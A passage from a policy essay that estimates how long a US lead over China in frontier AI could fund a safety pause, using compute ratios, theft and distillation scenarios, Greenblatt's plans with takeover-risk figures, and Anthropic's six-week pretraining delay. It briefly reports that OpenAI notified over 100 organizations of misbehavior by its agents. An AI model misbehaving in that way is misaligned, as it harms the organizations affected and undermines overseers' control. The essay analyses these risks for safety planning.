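The lead also varies by skill. In July 2026, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American lead may therefore be longer in hacking than in general ability. The most important skill for a pause is probably AI research itself, which a general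 index measures only indirectly.

### Forethought's argument that a lead can be rebuilt

If the United States used up a seven-month lead by pausing for safety work, it might later regain the lead. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, October 2026) argues that the real American advantage is computing power, not a research lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Wang estimates about seven times. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one.

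Parrack would limit the pace of research, for example by capping the computing power that companies spend on it, while letting them continue to sell and use AI. He thinks this might slow the United States only slightly or not at all, because racing has already caused setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it had to notify more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. His argument is plausible, but it depends on how many of those setbacks a slower pace would have prevented.

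Parrack's main argument is about how much faster a lab can do research with more computing power. AI systems now do part of that research, so a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that it would work only about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' AI is equally capable, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If speed does grow with the square root of computing power, a lab needs four times the computing power to work twice as fast.

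Suppose the American lab is six months ahead and stops for six months, until the Chinese lab catches up. It then resumes at 1.9 times the Chinese lab's speed, so each month of work adds 0.9 months to its lead:

time to rebuild = lead spent ÷ (relative speed − 1) = 6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6.7 months

The pause and the recovery together take 12.7 months. Over that whole period the American lab advances no faster than the Chinese one.

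The leader could make the same average progress by working steadily at about 53% of full speed as by stopping and restarting. If the square-root relation holds, working steadily would use less than 30% of its research computing and leave the rest for safety, while stopping and restarting would free about 47% on average. Working steadily would also preserve the six-month lead, which a full pause would let fall to zero. On these numbers, working steadily is clearly better unless researchers have found a problem that makes it dangerous to continue.

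Parrack also argues that the United States would have far more AI at work even if its models were no better than China's. If China put half of its computing power into research, the United States could match that amount and still have 17 times as much as China left for other uses. With China's total as 1 and America's as 9, that is 8.5 against 0.5. If four American labs each matched China's research computing, instead of the country matching it once, the ratio would be 14 to one. Defense officials might find this more persuasive than the argument about research speed, because they would have more AI workers than China throughout the slowdown. But having more AI workers would help less if China's AI were much more capable.

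### What would slow the recovery

The 6.7-month figure assumes that the Chinese lab's pace and share of computing power stay constant for more than a year, and that the American lab knows how far ahead it is. If the American lab's lead were actually four months, a six-month halt would leave it two months behind. It would then need almost nine months, and probably longer, to get six months ahead, because it would start with weaker AI researchers.

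The argument could also fail if China concentrated its chips in one lab, which is one of three possibilities Parrack considers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* contends that national totals matter less than whether China can give one developer enough chips. It argues that China had enough to match the largest American training runs when xAI's Memphis cluster had about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. Keeping up would become much harder if a single model needed millions of chips, which CSIS expects by 2030 if current trends continue.

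The table applies the square-root relation to different advantages in computing power. The first row uses Parrack's own speed estimate.

| Situation | US lab's computing advantage | Relative speed | Time to rebuild a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 times | 1.9 | 6.7 months |
| Chinese lab doubles its computing power | 1.75 times | 1.3 | 19 months |
| Chinese lab triples its computing power | 1.2 times | 1.1 | More than 6 years |
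| Both countries pool everything | 9 times | 3.0 | 3 months |

If only China pooled its chips, the United States would lose most of its ability to recover. If both countries pooled their chips, the United States would recover more than twice as fast as in Parrack's estimate. This is an argument for giving the government power over computing, though the government could use that power to race instead.

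Chip smuggling and legal chip sales could have the same effect as pooling. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes American enforcement as leaky and undermined by smuggling. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* says the administration reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. One of them, Nvidia's H200, has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip. A rule based on a chip's age doesn't limit how many chips China can buy, so it doesn't protect the ratio that Parrack relies on. Anthropic describes a possible 2028 in which American policymakers have left such loopholes open and Chinese companies have caught up.

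Chinese factories are less likely to close the gap soon. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will still be behind in 2027 and 2028, and that AI could start improving extremely quickly in those years. In that forecast, China still depends partly on smuggled chips and wafers. Security agencies could therefore do a lot to protect America's ability to recover by enforcing export controls better.

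Distillation, or copying a model through its outputs, has a more complicated effect. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone planning a slowdown should ask how the gap between US and Chinese models would change if the United States slowed. They separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggling and espionage. Lifland and colleagues expect a US slowdown to slow China too.

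Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the Chinese lab's pace comes from American models, and that an American halt removes that third at once. The Chinese lab would then need nine months to close a six-month lead. In practice, the effect would come later, because the Chinese lab could keep learning from models that American companies had already released. It would also resume copying when the American lab resumed work, so the lead would take longer to rebuild. To rebuild it quickly, an American company might have to keep its newest models off the market.

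Publishing weights or research methods gives away more than answering questions does, because anyone can build on them. If American developers kept publishing their safety research during a pause, they would need to decide which results might also help a rival build stronger models.

### How theft could erase the lead

If a spy copied the American lab's weights and erased a six-month lead, the lab would still have more chips, and at Parrack's speed it would be six months ahead again after 6.7 months. But if the spy copied the lab's best model every six months, the lab's lead would never exceed 5.4 months and would average only 2.7. A government that expected to be able to pause for six months would have, on average, less than half that time. Theft of research methods would be worse in one respect, because the Chinese lab could also use them to build its next model.

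Parrack and Hastings-Woodhouse both cite RAND for the view that frontier labs would probably need help to protect their weights from a state. Companies are less able than governments to detect a recruited employee or tampered hardware. Government help would therefore make any estimate of the lead more reliable, whoever decided how to use the lead.

Parrack also sees pacing as a way to gain time for security work. A steady slowdown is more secure than a full halt because the lab keeps advancing beyond whatever a thief has already taken.

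### Greenblatt's plans

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers how much time might be available under different amounts of political will. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes these situations:

- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
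- **Plan C:** A leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. It aims to hand the work over quickly to AI systems that it can trust well enough, even if the methods are "janky".
- **Plan D:** The company as a whole isn't willing to do much, and a small internal team works with a limited amount of computing power.

Greenblatt also describes a Plan E, with even less willingness to wait. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are his personal judgments, and he doesn't attribute the whole difference to time. Governments and companies that are willing to wait are also more likely to spend money on safety and act on bad news.

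Today's leads are not long enough for all of these plans. An American company that is three and a half months ahead is toward the lower end of the range for Plan C. Plan B requires a lead of at least a year, but the American lead over China has averaged seven months, so the government would have to lengthen it before relying on it. Security agencies could help do that.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

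Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

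The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later in the project's model, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Two and a half days is about 6% of six weeks.

The main reason is that Anthropic didn't stop its research. Its staff could continue to run experiments and improve existing models, and could probably use some of the chips they had reserved for the postponed run. Anything they learned could go into the new model, which would start late but be better than it would have been in November. The company mainly loses the new model's help with research during those six weeks. If that help would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a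 half days.

The estimate of two to three days may leave out other sources of delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which might slow it more than the postponed run. But a delay of a few days might protect several months of Anthropic's lead if the company used the time to make its weights harder to steal.

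Delaying the use of each new model to develop its successor would have a larger effect, because the delay recurs with every generation. Anthropic has agreed to try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout a period of rapid AI progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. His estimates for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests as a legal requirement are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

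Lifland doesn't think any of this is enough. He believes many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, and that only an agreement with China could provide them. Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown could be enough. They differ mainly on how hard it is to align very powerful AI, and more accurate estimates of the lead wouldn't settle that.

### One firm, one government, or two

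Anthropic's six-week delay was a real decision, so it gives a rough idea of how much of its lead a company might give up. If Anthropic had been three and a half months ahead of its nearest American rival, the delay would have used about 40% of its lead. But Anthropic may not have had that lead, and it might have been willing to wait longer.

A government that bound all its domestic firms could use their lead over China, which is about seven months. If it also used 40% of the lead, it could pause for 2.8 months. If it used less than 20%, the pause would be shorter than Anthropic's. That threshold would be 35% if the lead were only four months, and 10% if it were 14. No one has measured what share of the lead security officials would agree to use, and that share probably affects the length of a pause more than an error of a month or two in estimating the lead.

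The government could slow AI research for much longer than it could stop it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that a company use at most 15% of its computing power for research to make AI more capable, compared with 64% in their example of a company today. They estimate that this limit would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if it started in January 2027.

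Parrack's numbers suggest that the United States could do this without quickly losing its lead. If the American lab cut the share of its computing power used for research from 64% to 15%, its research computing would fall from 3.5 times the Chinese lab's to about 0.8 times. By the square-root relation, it would then work at about 90% of the Chinese lab's speed, and a six-month lead would last more than five years. If the Chinese lab also doubled its computing power, the lead would last about 17 months. But Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

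An agreement between the United States and China could allow the longest pause, but the two countries' lead over developers elsewhere is hard to estimate. If RAND's figures are shares of the world total, all other countries together had about 11% of AI computing power in 2025. A developer in one of those countries could still start from the best published model weights, which were only about four months behind the frontier in early 2026. The table assumes a lead of three years, which could be far too long or too short.

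Problems with monitoring may end an agreement before other countries catch up. Gan estimates that a pause could last about 19 months, far less than the ten years in Greenblatt's Plan A. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Gan's estimate is shorter in large part because it assumes that computing power continues to grow during the pause. An agreement that also limited the supply of new chips might last much longer. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify such limits.

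The table shows full halts in frontier development, except in the first row, where Anthropic postponed only pretraining. A government that postponed only pretraining would probably also delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

| Who pauses | Lead over nearest unbound rival | Share spent | Feasible pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 3.5 months (measured once, in 2025) | 40% (inferred from Anthropic's delay) | 1.4 months |
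| US government binding its own firms, willing to wait | 7 months (measured average, 2023–2025) | 40% (assumed) | 2.8 months |
| US government binding its own firms, in a hurry | 7 months (measured average, 2023–2025) | 10% (assumed) | 0.7 months |
| United States and China, with verification | 36 months (assumed) | 40% (assumed) | 14 months |
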